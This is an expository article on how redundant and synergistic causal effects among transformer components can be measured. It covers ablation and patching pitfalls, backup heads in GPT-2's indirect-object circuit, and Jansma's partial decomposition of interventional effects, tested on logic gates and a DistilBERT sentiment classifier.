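# Redundant and synergistic causal effects among the components of a language model

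## Why testing one component at a time can miss a joint cause

Several parts of a system can jointly affect its output. Such a causal effect is redundant if intervening on any one of the parts is enough to produce it, and synergistic if producing it takes an intervention on several parts together. The distinction matters in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. Researchers often disable one part of a language model, measure how the output changes, and credit the part with that change. This method works badly when a second part can do the same job, because the output then hardly changes. It also misleads when two parts are useless without each other, because each gets credit for the whole effect.

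### The components of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. At every position, the model starts with a vector that represents the token there, and a stack of layers adds more vectors to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

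Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, passing the stream through a bank of neurons and adding the result back. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits.

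The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. Every later component takes its input from the whole sum, so if two heads write the same information, a later component receives only the total. A component can also cancel another's output by writing the negative of that output, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

Researchers represent a model's components and their connections as a computational graph. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from one component to another if the output of the first is an input to the second. A circuit is a part of this graph that accounts for a particular behaviour.

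### Setting a component to a chosen value

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an intervention as fixing a chosen set of variables at chosen values. A constant replaces the rule that computes each of those variables, and every other rule stays the same. In a transformer, for example, we can run the model on a prompt, overwrite the output of one attention head, and let the later layers use the new value. Geiger and colleagues point out that nobody can intervene on a brain or an economy with comparable precision.

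An ablation removes a component's signal, and researchers disagree about what to replace it with. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three replacements in use: zeros, the component's average activation over a dataset, and its activation on another prompt. Zero is an arbitrary value, and using it also removes the average, which later components may rely on as a constant background. Researchers who favor activations from another prompt argue that both zeros and averages can push the model into states that no real text would produce.

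Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) showed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the choice of replacement value also determines how much signal an ablation removes. They compared matched pairs of true and false statements and placed every replacement value on a scale. On this scale, +1 is the component's activation on the current statement, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement the model was given. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 4 erases the difference. When the model is given the true statement, setting the neuron to zero puts it at −4 on the scale, far past the false statement's value, which adds a strong signal for the wrong answer. Averages fall near the midpoint over a balanced dataset but can be far from it for a single pair.

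*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two procedures that use a pair of prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" (clean) and "The Louvre is in" (corrupted). In noising, the researcher saves activations from a run on the corrupted prompt, then runs the model on the clean prompt while overwriting chosen components with the saved values. If "Rome" is no longer the top prediction, the clean values of those components were necessary for it. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt while overwriting chosen components with values saved from the clean run. If "Rome" becomes the top prediction again, those components were sufficient to restore it. Both procedures trace only what differs between the prompts. A component that detects that the text is in English has much the same activation in both runs, so neither procedure will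 find it.

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. It ignores components that raise both scores equally, and contributions to the residual stream affect it almost additively, which is not true of probabilities. For example, if two components each add 2 to a logit difference that would otherwise be 0, the probability of the right answer in a two-way choice is 98% with both components, 88% with one and 50% with neither. Removing one lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 48, so the two look like substitutes even though their contributions to the logit difference add. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, the logit difference can rise merely because an intervention lowered the wrong answer's score.

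### Two toy outputs

Suppose an output's logit difference is 4 when two components, A and B, both work. The table shows the logit difference for each combination of working and non-working components under three possible arrangements.

| Components that work | Either one suffices | The output requires both | Each adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
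| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing one component at a time means starting from the top row and removing only A or only B. If either component is enough to produce the output, neither removal changes anything, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that neither component is a cause. Removing both, however, eliminates all 4 points. If the output requires both components, removing either one eliminates all 4 points. The single tests then identify both A and B as causes, but the measured effects add up to 8 points when the output has only 4.

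The change in the output when a researcher intervenes on a given set of components together is a subset effect, and the part of it that the effects of the smaller subsets do not add up to is an interaction. For a pair,

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B).

The interaction between two components is the points lost when both are removed, minus the points lost when each is removed alone. If either component suffices, removing one doesn't lower the score but removing both lowers it by 4 points, so the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. If the output requires both, removing either one or both lowers the score by 4 points, so the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. If their contributions add, the interaction is 0. Testing one component at a time doesn't measure the loss from removing both, which is needed to calculate the interaction.

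Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores components. If either component suffices, restoring A or B alone recovers the full 4 points. If the output requires both, restoring only one recovers nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda concluded that noising finds both members of a pair that must work together, while denoising finds both members of a pair of substitutes. Chen and colleagues added the case where the components contribute additively, which both procedures recover in full. They also observed that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they leave groups of substitutes incomplete. The terms can be confusing because the same pair of substitutes has a synergistic effect under removal, where removing only one does no damage, and a redundant effect under restoration.

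### The indirect object identification task

The best-known example in a real language model comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how the model continues sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the logit difference compares it with "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has a simple solution: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

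Wang and colleagues traced this solution to 26 heads with seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous-token heads' output |
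| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the logit of the right name, for the most part, once the name movers are gone |

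Both toy arrangements have rough counterparts here. The name movers pick out "Mary" only because the S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", and the S-inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect the repetition. This chain resembles the output that requires both components. The three name movers do much the same thing in parallel, so they are closer to substitutes or to the additive case. The negative name movers fit neither pattern because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

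Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. Most roles had several heads, so they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had not overlooked a copy. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured again which heads acted directly on the logits, other heads had taken the name movers' place. They classed as backups the eight with the largest effects that belonged to no other group, using a threshold they call arbitrary. Testing single heads in the intact model had not revealed this role, which appeared only when they removed a whole group. Their early tests of the MLP layers gave a similar result. The model could still do the task without any one MLP layer other than the first, but not when they knocked out all the later ones together.

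Researchers still disagree about how the backups work. The usual account is that they switch on when the name movers fail. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that three of the four backups most like name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are in place. Ahmad and colleagues argue that heads that seem to respond when a component is removed were already opposing it in the intact model, and that the removal merely releases them.

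Wang and colleagues also looked for joint effects beyond those of the backups. They reasoned that if their 26 heads made up the complete circuit, removing any subset of them should have the same result in the full model as in the circuit running alone. There are about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole roles gave small discrepancies. A greedy search, which added heads one at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible, found subsets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Those subsets mixed heads from different roles and had no obvious interpretation.

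### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traced these difficulties to an old problem in philosophy. Interpretability experiments rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. Under this theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The theory can miss causes when an effect has several, each sufficient alone. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and it shatters. It would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke the bottle.

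Mueller separates two versions of the story in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks strike together, the breaking is overdetermined. In his network version, two neurons feed a third, and either one alone drives it almost to its maximum response. Removing one therefore makes little difference, and a search over single neurons discards both. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's finds the bottle already broken, her throw preempts his. Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, because the working component nullifies the backup's contribution for as long as it works. He holds that a single ablation would find the working component and miss the backup. But the bottle breaks without Suzy's rock too, so a perfect backup would hide the working component as well. Ablation can usually still detect the working component because real backups compensate only in part.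 Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of about 70% compensation, which leaves about 30% of the original effect visible.

Preemption and overdetermination call for different searches. With preemption, a researcher can remove the components already found and look for new ones that start to matter. With overdetermination there are no such components to start from, and Mueller concludes that some search over sets of components may be unavoidable. He also recommends injecting high activations into inactive components, by the same logic as denoising.

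Mueller argues that missing even a few components matters because the misses are systematic. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single tests will hide the more redundant kinds. He grants that partial causes are easier to handle because networks are continuous, so even a partly redundant component leaves some trace. But researchers usually keep only the components whose effect passes a threshold, which again treats each component as either a cause or not.

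Mueller acknowledged that the evidence for this argument was limited. In 2024 there were clear examples of preemption in language models, but nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. He expected that several causes of one effect would more often add up, as in the third column of the table, and single tests can find components of that sort. But single tests cannot measure how often real components act as substitutes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an early study that removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. That result is equally consistent with heads that do nothing and heads that compensate for one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical readings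 on every single-component measurement of the intact model.

Intervening on sets of components can distinguish redundancy from synergy, but it produces a long list of subset effects that still need interpretation. Abel Jansma's decomposition, published in January 2025, offers an interpretation by splitting these effects into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. It addresses a question that single-component tests leave open: which sets of components drive an output, and how do the components in each set combine to produce it?

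## Two-input logic gates: the decomposition worked by hand

The interaction between two components is a single number, so it cannot show that a pair is partly redundant and partly synergistic. Information theorists faced the same problem when studying how several signals jointly carry a message. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate the redundant and synergistic parts. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, extended their method from information to the effects of interventions.

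### Splitting information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two variables, the sources, carry information about a third, the target. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates redundant and synergistic information with two letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is redundant, because either letter is enough. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic, because neither letter is useful alone. Information that only one source carries is unique to that source.

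That makes four unknown amounts for two sources, but there are only three quantities to measure:

- information from source 1 = redundant + unique to 1
- information from source 2 = redundant + unique to 2
- information from both = redundant + unique to 1 + unique to 2 + synergistic

Subtracting the first two lines from the third leaves synergistic minus redundant information. This difference is the older measure of interaction among three variables, and Williams and Beer gave an example where it misleads. Their two sources carry half a bit of redundant information and half a bit of synergistic information, so the interaction is zero. With three sources, the interaction can be the same for pure redundancy and pure synergy. It is +1 bit for three copies of one coin flip, which are purely redundant, and also for three independent flips when the target is whether the number of heads is odd,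 which is purely synergistic.

A fourth equation is therefore needed, and Williams and Beer supplied it by defining redundancy directly. For each value of the target, they took the least information that any source provides about that value, then averaged over the values. The other three amounts then follow by subtraction. This approach is called partial information decomposition.

### Antichains

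With three or more components, an effect can be redundant and synergistic at once. One of Jansma's examples is an output that switches on when at least two of three inputs are on. If all three inputs are initially off, turning on one has no effect, but turning on any two switches the output on. The effect is therefore redundant among the pairs and synergistic within each pair. This is written as a list of sets, {1,2}{1,3}{2,3}.

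Such a list is an antichain if no set in it contains another. The list {1}{1,2} isn't one, because {1,2} contains {1}. Components 1 and 2 together can do anything component 1 can do alone, so adding {1,2} to the list changes nothing.

Two components have four antichains:

| Antichain | Effect it stands for |
|---|---|
| {1}{2} | Redundant: either component is enough |
| {1} | Unique to component 1 |
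| {2} | Unique to component 2 |
| {1,2} | Synergistic: both components are necessary |

With three components, the decomposition has 18 terms. Seven consist of a single set: three single components, three pairs and the triple. Four list two or more single components, and four list two or more pairs. The remaining three list a single component and the pair formed by the other two. For example, {1}{2,3} stands for an effect that component 1 can produce alone and that components 2 and 3 can produce together.

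Williams and Beer ordered the antichains by how easy it is to get at the effect. Antichain α is at or below antichain β if every set in β contains at least one set in α:

α ≤ β if, for every B in β, some A in α satisfies A ⊆ B.

The element {1}{2} lies at the bottom because access to either component is enough. Both {1} and {2} lie above it, but neither is above the other, and {1,2} lies at the top. This ordered collection is called the redundancy lattice.

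### From running totals to atoms

Let R(α) be the amount of effect that every set in α can produce. R is a running total, because it includes everything that is available even more easily. If C(β) is the atom of β, the amount that belongs to β and to nothing below it, then

R(α) = sum of C(β) over all β ≤ α.

Möbius inversion recovers the atoms from the running totals. On a simple sequence it is plain subtraction: if a running total goes 3, 5, 9, the separate amounts are 3, 2 and 4. A lattice has branches, and subtracting two branches removes whatever lies below both of them twice, so the inversion adds that part back. For two components,

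C({1,2}) = R({1,2}) − R({1}) − R({2}) + R({1}{2}).

The coefficients +1, −1, −1 and +1 are values of the Möbius function, which depends only on the ordering, not on the measurements.

In *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (Jansma, 2025), the same inversion over plain sets, without the lists, gives the ordinary interaction. If intervening on nothing has no effect, that is R({1,2}) − R({1}) − R({2}). The two formulas differ only in the last term, so for any pair

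synergistic effect = interaction + redundant effect.

The interaction comes from measurement. The redundant effect comes from a definition, and everything that is contentious about the decomposition enters there.

### Effects in place of information

Jansma holds that a causal decomposition has to start from interventions, and he rejects an earlier method that split observed statistics instead. His measure for a set S of components is the maximal average causal effect, or MACE:

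MACE(S) = the largest value, over all pairs of settings x and x′, of (average output with S set to x) − (average output with S set to x′).

Variables outside S behave as they normally would, and MACE averages over their behaviour. The more common average treatment effect compares two settings that the researcher chose in advance. MACE instead uses the pair of settings whose average outputs differ most, so it measures how far a set can move the output but not which setting raises or lowers it.

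For an antichain with several sets, Jansma takes the smallest of their effects:

R(α) = the minimum of MACE(A) over the sets A in α.

If component 1 can move the output by 10 points and component 2 by 4, then either one can move it by 4, and R({1}{2}) is 4. This minimum rule copies a simplified version of Williams and Beer's definition that uses the smallest mutual information overall, without going through the target's values one at a time. Writing M₁, M₂ and M₁₂ for the effects of component 1, component 2 and both, the four atoms of a pair are:

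- redundant: min(M₁, M₂)
- unique to 1: M₁ − min(M₁, M₂)
- unique to 2: M₂ − min(M₁, M₂)
- synergistic: M₁₂ − max(M₁, M₂)

### OR, AND, XOR and COPY

Jansma's first examples are logic gates with two inputs, each of which is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Setting the first input to 1 makes the output 1. Setting it to 0 makes the output equal to the second input, so the average output is p. The first input therefore has an effect of 1 − p, and by symmetry so does the second. Setting both inputs can change the output from 0 to 1, so their joint effect is 1. The redundant effect is 1 − p, neither input has a unique effect, and the synergistic effect is 1 − (1 − p) = p.

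An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Setting the first input to 0 forces the output to 0, and setting it to 1 gives an average output of p. Each input alone has an effect of p, so the redundant effect is p and the synergistic effect is 1 − p. These two values are swapped for an OR gate.

An XOR gate outputs 1 if its inputs differ. If the second input is 1 with probability p, the average output is 1 − p when the first input is 1 and p when the first input is 0. The effect of the first input is the absolute difference, |1 − 2p|. A COPY gate outputs the first input and ignores the second, so the first input has an effect of 1, the second has an effect of 0, and the two together have an effect of 1.

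| Gate | Redundant | Unique to input 1 | Synergistic | Redundant / synergistic at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − p | 0 | p | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| AND | p | 0 | 1 − p | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| XOR | \|1 − 2p\| | 0 | 1 − \|1 − 2p\| | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 / 1 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| COPY | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The effect of an OR gate goes from almost all redundant to almost all synergistic as p rises, even though the gate itself stays the same. This happens because an intervention on one input leaves the other at its usual value. When p is small, the other input is usually 0, so switching either input to 1 turns the output on. When p is large, the other input is usually 1, so reliably changing the output requires switching both inputs to 0.

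The two extremes match the earlier pair of substitutes. The effect is entirely redundant at p = 0 (denoising) and entirely synergistic at p = 1 (noising). A statement that two components are redundant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state of everything the researcher did not change, which in a language model depends on the prompts.

In the middle column, where p = 0.5, OR and AND have identical atoms. A device that outputs the average of its two inputs has the same atoms, since each input alone moves the average by 0.5 and both together move it by 1. The decomposition therefore cannot distinguish these three mechanisms in this context.

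### When the atoms cannot be negative

The older interaction measure can be negative, which is hard to interpret as an amount of anything. Williams and Beer proved that their atoms never are, and Jansma extended the result to causal effects. Under the minimum rule, an atom has a simple form:

C(α) = R(α) − the largest R(β) among the antichains β immediately below α.

If R never decreases going up the lattice, this difference is never negative. R has that property whenever adding components to a set never lowers the set's effect. If α lies below β, the set in β with the smallest effect contains some set from α. That subset's effect can't be larger, so R(α) is at most R(β).

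Jansma defines the total synergistic effect as the sum of the atoms of all antichains that contain no single component. Because the atoms are nonnegative, if a researcher can compute only some of them, their sum is still a lower bound on the total.

The decomposition depends on the condition that effects never fall as a set grows. Jansma calls this condition obvious. It holds for gates with independent inputs, because the effect of setting one input is an average over the other input's values, and a joint intervention can pick the best of those values. It can fail when something hidden influences both an input and the output. For example, suppose a hidden coin flip determines component B, and the output equals component A if B matches the coin and 0 otherwise. When B is not fixed, it always matches, so setting A moves the output by 1. If the researcher also fixes B, it matches only half the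 time, and A and B together move the average output by only 0.5. The synergistic atom is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

In a language model, the prompt can play the same role as the coin. A head's normal activation and the right answer both depend on the prompt, so fixing the head at one value for every prompt breaks the match between them. Ablations can also violate the condition for a simpler reason, which is that they use one replacement value instead of searching for the most effective setting. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing a name mover and a negative name mover together may change the logit difference less than removing the name mover alone, because the two heads have opposite effects on it. Researchers therefore have to check whether the condition holds in a language model.

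### The size of the lattice

The number of antichains grows much faster than the number of sets. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, list both counts:

| Components | Antichains | Nonempty sets of components |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

The antichain counts are the Dedekind numbers minus two, and mathematicians know those numbers only up to the ninth. A standard software package formerly built every antichain, ordered them, and solved for the atoms one by one from the bottom. In practice this worked for up to three variables.

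*The Fast Möbius Transform* (Jansma, Mediano and Rosas, 2024) gives a formula for the coefficients that doesn't require constructing the ordering. The coefficient of R(α) in the atom C(β), where α ≤ β, depends on two collections of sets. The collection for α contains every subset, including the empty set, of the complements of α's sets, where a set's complement is the components it leaves out. The collection for β is defined in the same way. The formula uses the sets that are in α's collection but not in β's. If any of these contains another, the coefficient is 0. Otherwise it is +1 when their number is even and −1 when it is odd. For example, with two components, let α = {1}{2} and β = {1,2}. The complements of α's sets are {2} and {1}, so α's collection consists of {1}, {2} and the empty set, while β's contains only the empty set. This leaves {1} and {2}, neither of which contains the other,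 so the coefficient is +1, as in the formula for synergy above.

Computing all the coefficients for five variables took less than an hour on a standard laptop. Nobody has to repeat the calculation, because only about 0.5% of the coefficients are nonzero and the whole table fits in 400 kilobytes. Jansma and colleagues used the table to compute all 7,579 atoms for five frequency bands of the brain's electrical activity in under a minute. They estimate that a table for six variables would take up more than 400 gigabytes.

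The transform speeds up the arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce the number of measurements or make the results easier to read. Jansma points out that one antichain on n components can contain as many sets as there are ways to choose half of the components, which is 10 for five components and 252 for ten. He considers decompositions beyond about five variables too hard to interpret to be of much practical use, though he thinks the growth accurately reflects how many ways components can share an effect.

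### A shortcut through thresholds

If effects never fall as a set grows, the minimum rule leaves most of the lattice empty. Jansma's paper does not make this point, but it follows from his definitions in a few steps.

For a threshold t of zero or more, L(t) is the list of all sets of components that have an effect above t and contain no smaller set that does. No set in L(t) contains another, so L(t) is an antichain. As t rises from zero to the effect of all the components together, L(t) moves from sets that are easy to control to sets that require more coordination.

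1. Since R(α) is the smallest effect among the sets in α, it equals the length of the range of t over which every set in α has an effect above t.
2. At a given t, every set in α has an effect above t exactly when each of them contains a set from L(t). A set with an effect above t either is minimal or contains a minimal one. Conversely, a set that contains a member of L(t) must itself have an effect above t, because effects never fall. By the definition of the ordering, this means that L(t) ≤ α.
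3. R(α) is therefore the total length of the ranges of t over which L(t) is some antichain β at or below α. Adding up these lengths separately for each β gives R(α) as a sum over all β ≤ α.
4. The atoms satisfy this same equation, and Möbius inversion has only one solution. So the atom C(β) is the length of the range of t over which L(t) is exactly β.

L(t) can change only where t passes the effect of some set. A group of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets, so at most 2ⁿ − 1 atoms are nonzero. A researcher can find them all by sorting the subset effects and listing the minimal sets for t between each value and the next.

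Two later papers support the derivation. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) describes each antichain as the minimal sets for which a yes-or-no function gives "yes". Here the function gives "yes" when a set's effect exceeds t. Van Santen and colleagues proved the result for any quantity that never falls as a set grows. They also noted that the nonzero atoms all lie on a single chain, so that of any two, one is below the other.

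One of Jansma's three-input examples is a good test. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by a fixed rule. Under rule 190, a cell's next value is (A XOR B) OR C, where B is the cell itself and A and C are its neighbours. Suppose every cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Setting A alone or B alone has no effect on the average next value. Setting C alone has an effect of 0.5, as does setting any pair, and setting all three has an effect of 1.

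For thresholds below 0.5, the minimal sets are {C} and {A,B}. Between 0.5 and 1, the only minimal set is {A,B,C}. The decomposition therefore has two nonzero atoms out of 18, each equal to 0.5. One is redundant between C and the pair {A,B}, and the other is a synergy of all three. Jansma describes the same two atoms for this rule. The calculation used seven effects and did not require a Möbius function.

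The limit on nonzero atoms also applies to the study of brain activity, because that study used the minimum rule for information. Under this rule, at most 31 of the 7,579 atoms could be nonzero, whatever the data. The study found 27 that differed from chance.

Some summaries require even fewer effects. A threshold's list contains a single component exactly when some component alone has an effect above that threshold. Jansma's total synergistic effect is therefore the effect of all components together minus the largest effect of any one of them. Calculating it takes n + 1 effects instead of 2ⁿ − 1. The atom at the bottom of the lattice, which is the amount that every component can produce alone, equals the smallest single-component effect, so calculating it takes n effects.

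The full decomposition takes a lot of computation because it requires so many interventions. Five components have 31 subset effects to measure, ten have 1,023, and twenty have more than a million. These counts are for one replacement value per component, as in an ordinary ablation. MACE requires more interventions because it compares settings. If each component has two possible settings, a researcher can fix it at either one or leave it alone, which makes about 59,000 combinations for ten components. Jansma also identifies calculating MACE as the bottleneck.

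### An additive system

The minimum rule makes all this possible, but it has a serious weakness. Another of Jansma's examples is a chemical network in which two substances, X₁ and X₂, each turn into a molecule Y, at rates 10 and 1. They can also combine to form Y in a joint reaction with rate k₃, and Y breaks down at rate 1. The concentration of Y settles at

Y = 10X₁ + X₂ + k₃X₁X₂.

Remove the joint reaction by setting k₃ to 0, and the two substances contribute to Y quite separately. Adding one unit of X₁ raises Y by 10, adding one unit of X₂ raises it by 1, and adding both raises it by 11. Jansma divides these figures by the starting concentration, which changes none of the proportions. The interaction is 11 − 10 − 1 = 0, but the atoms are:

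- redundant: min(10, 1) = 1
- unique to X₁: 10 − 1 = 9
- unique to X₂: 1 − 1 = 0
- synergistic: 11 − 10 = 1

So the rule finds redundancy and synergy even though neither substance affects what the other does. It gives X₂ no unique effect, although X₂ makes its own molecules of Y. The rule always leaves at least one source with nothing unique, because it treats whatever the weaker source provides as entirely shared. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) makes this point about information.

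The rule compares how much information each input provides about the target, regardless of whether it is the same information. Researchers raised this objection early on against Williams and Beer's definition, using an example that Liardi and colleagues call the two-bit copy. In this example, the target records the results of two independent coin flips. Each flip provides one bit, so the rule counts one bit as redundant, even though the flips share no information.

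In the additive system, the atoms are correct under one reading. Either substance alone can raise Y by 1, so one unit of the effect is redundant, and raising Y by more than 1 takes both, so one unit is synergistic. But the synergistic value of 1 is wrong if it is taken as evidence that the components work together, for instance that one processes the other's output. Restoring the joint reaction doesn't solve the problem. Starting from one unit of each substance, the interaction is then k₃, while the synergistic atom is 1 + 2k₃.

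This matters for transformers because the residual stream is a sum, so it is natural to start by assuming that two heads that write directly to the output contribute additively. The table applies the rule to the three toy outputs introduced earlier, each with a logit difference of 4.

| Arrangement | Intervention | Effect of A, of B, of both | Redundant | Synergistic | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
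| Either one suffices | Removing | 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Either one suffices | Restoring | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| The output requires both | Removing | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| The output requires both | Restoring | 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Each adds 2 | Removing or restoring | 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The rule handles the first two arrangements well but distorts the additive one, where it divides the effect equally between redundancy and synergy and leaves nothing unique to either component. The distortion grows with the number of components. If ten heads each add the same amount to the logit difference, the total synergistic effect is the effect of all ten minus the effect of one, or 90% of the whole. A high synergy score for a group of heads may therefore mean only that the group is large and its members contribute separately.

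Van Santen and colleagues measured a similar distortion for information. They simulated outputs from a logistic model in which two inputs have separate, additive effects on the logit. The minimum rule assigned synergy to 86% of the cases. In 46% of the cases, the synergy did not exceed the redundancy, so a different rule could have set it to zero.

### What could replace the minimum rule

For a pair, the unique effects are M₁ minus the redundant effect and M₂ minus the redundant effect, and the synergistic effect is the interaction plus the redundant effect. If none of these effects may be negative, the redundant effect can be at most the smaller of M₁ and M₂. It must be at least zero, or at least the size of the interaction when the interaction is negative. The minimum rule always sets the redundant effect to its upper limit, so it gives the largest redundancy and synergy that nonnegative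 atoms allow.

For the chemical network, the lower limit gives a sensible answer of no redundancy, no synergy, and unique effects of 10 and 1. Van Santen and colleagues studied the corresponding choice for information in random systems of three and four sources. In 21% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of system, it was impossible to put every pair of groups at the lower limit at once and keep all atoms nonnegative. The lower limit can also miss both redundancy and synergy when a pair is redundant in some respects and synergistic in others, because the pair's interaction can then be zero.

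Another approach is to choose interventions that eliminate redundancy. In *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) set each input independently and uniformly at random, then measure how much information the inputs carry about the output. In their framework, independent inputs have no redundancy, so synergy is the joint information minus the sum of what each input carries alone. For an AND gate, each input carries 0.311 bits and the two together carry 0.811, so the synergy is 0.189 bits. For the same gate, the minimum rule gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

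This approach needs far fewer terms, but it is poorly suited to finding substitutes because it assigns zero redundancy even to components that can replace each other. It also finds synergy in plain addition. The sum of two independent random bits carries 1.5 bits of information about them, and each bit alone accounts for 0.5, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy.

Jansma anticipated the criticism. He calls his definition "deliberately simple", to keep the general method easy to follow, and invites others to replace it with any definition that agrees with the chosen measure of effect for a single set. He offers two variants himself. One preserves the sign of each effect, for a test on a sentiment classifier. The other replaces MACE with the output that would have occurred under a particular intervention. He also notes that researchers use the minimum rule widely despite its simplicity, for example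 on recordings of the human brain. Wide use shows that the rule is practical, but it doesn't answer the objection about additive systems.

The reply is fair about the lattice and the inversion, since neither depends on the minimum rule, but choosing a replacement rule is harder. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition and find no consensus on the best. Matthias and colleagues proved that no definition can combine nonnegative atoms with two other basic properties of ordinary information. The threshold shortcut may also fail under a new rule, because it relies on taking a minimum. For a pair of components, researchers can keep the minimum rule and still avoid the worst misreading by reporting the interaction next to the atoms. Both can be calculated from the same three measurements, and an interaction near zero is a sign that the redundancy and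 synergy may come from addition alone.

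## A sentiment classifier: the first language-model test, and what changes for internal components

The January 2025 version of Jansma's paper tested the decomposition on logic gates, cellular automata and chemical networks. A later version added DistilBERT, a smaller relative of the language model BERT. The copy he used classifies text as positive or negative.

### Words as interventions

Jansma started from an unfinished sentence such as "this movie is" and recorded the model's logit for a positive rating. He then added a word to the end and took the change in the logit as the word's effect. For a phrase like "not bad", he measured the effects of "not" alone, "bad" alone, and both together. He repeated this with 25 openings, mostly about films and books.

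MACE, the largest difference between any two settings, has no sign, but a sentiment measure must distinguish words that raise the logit from words that lower it. Jansma therefore redefined the redundant effect as the strongest signed effect that every set in the antichain can achieve. If "horribly" lowers the logit by 3 and "bad" lowers it by 4, either word can lower it by 3, so the redundant effect is −3. If one word raises the logit and the other lowers it, they have no effect in common.

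| Phrase | What Jansma expected | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| horribly bad | Redundancy, since both words are negative | Strong negative redundancy |
| not bad | Synergy, since the phrase means something that neither word does | Strong positive synergy, plus negative redundancy |
| really bad | A unique effect of "bad" | Strong negative unique effect of "bad" |

The redundancy in "not bad" is negative because DistilBERT treats "not" as negative even by itself. The other results match what an English speaker would predict. The test is a fairly weak sanity check on three hand-picked phrases. A strong redundant effect doesn't show that two words overlap, because the minimum rule also finds redundancy when their effects simply add.

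### What the sign costs

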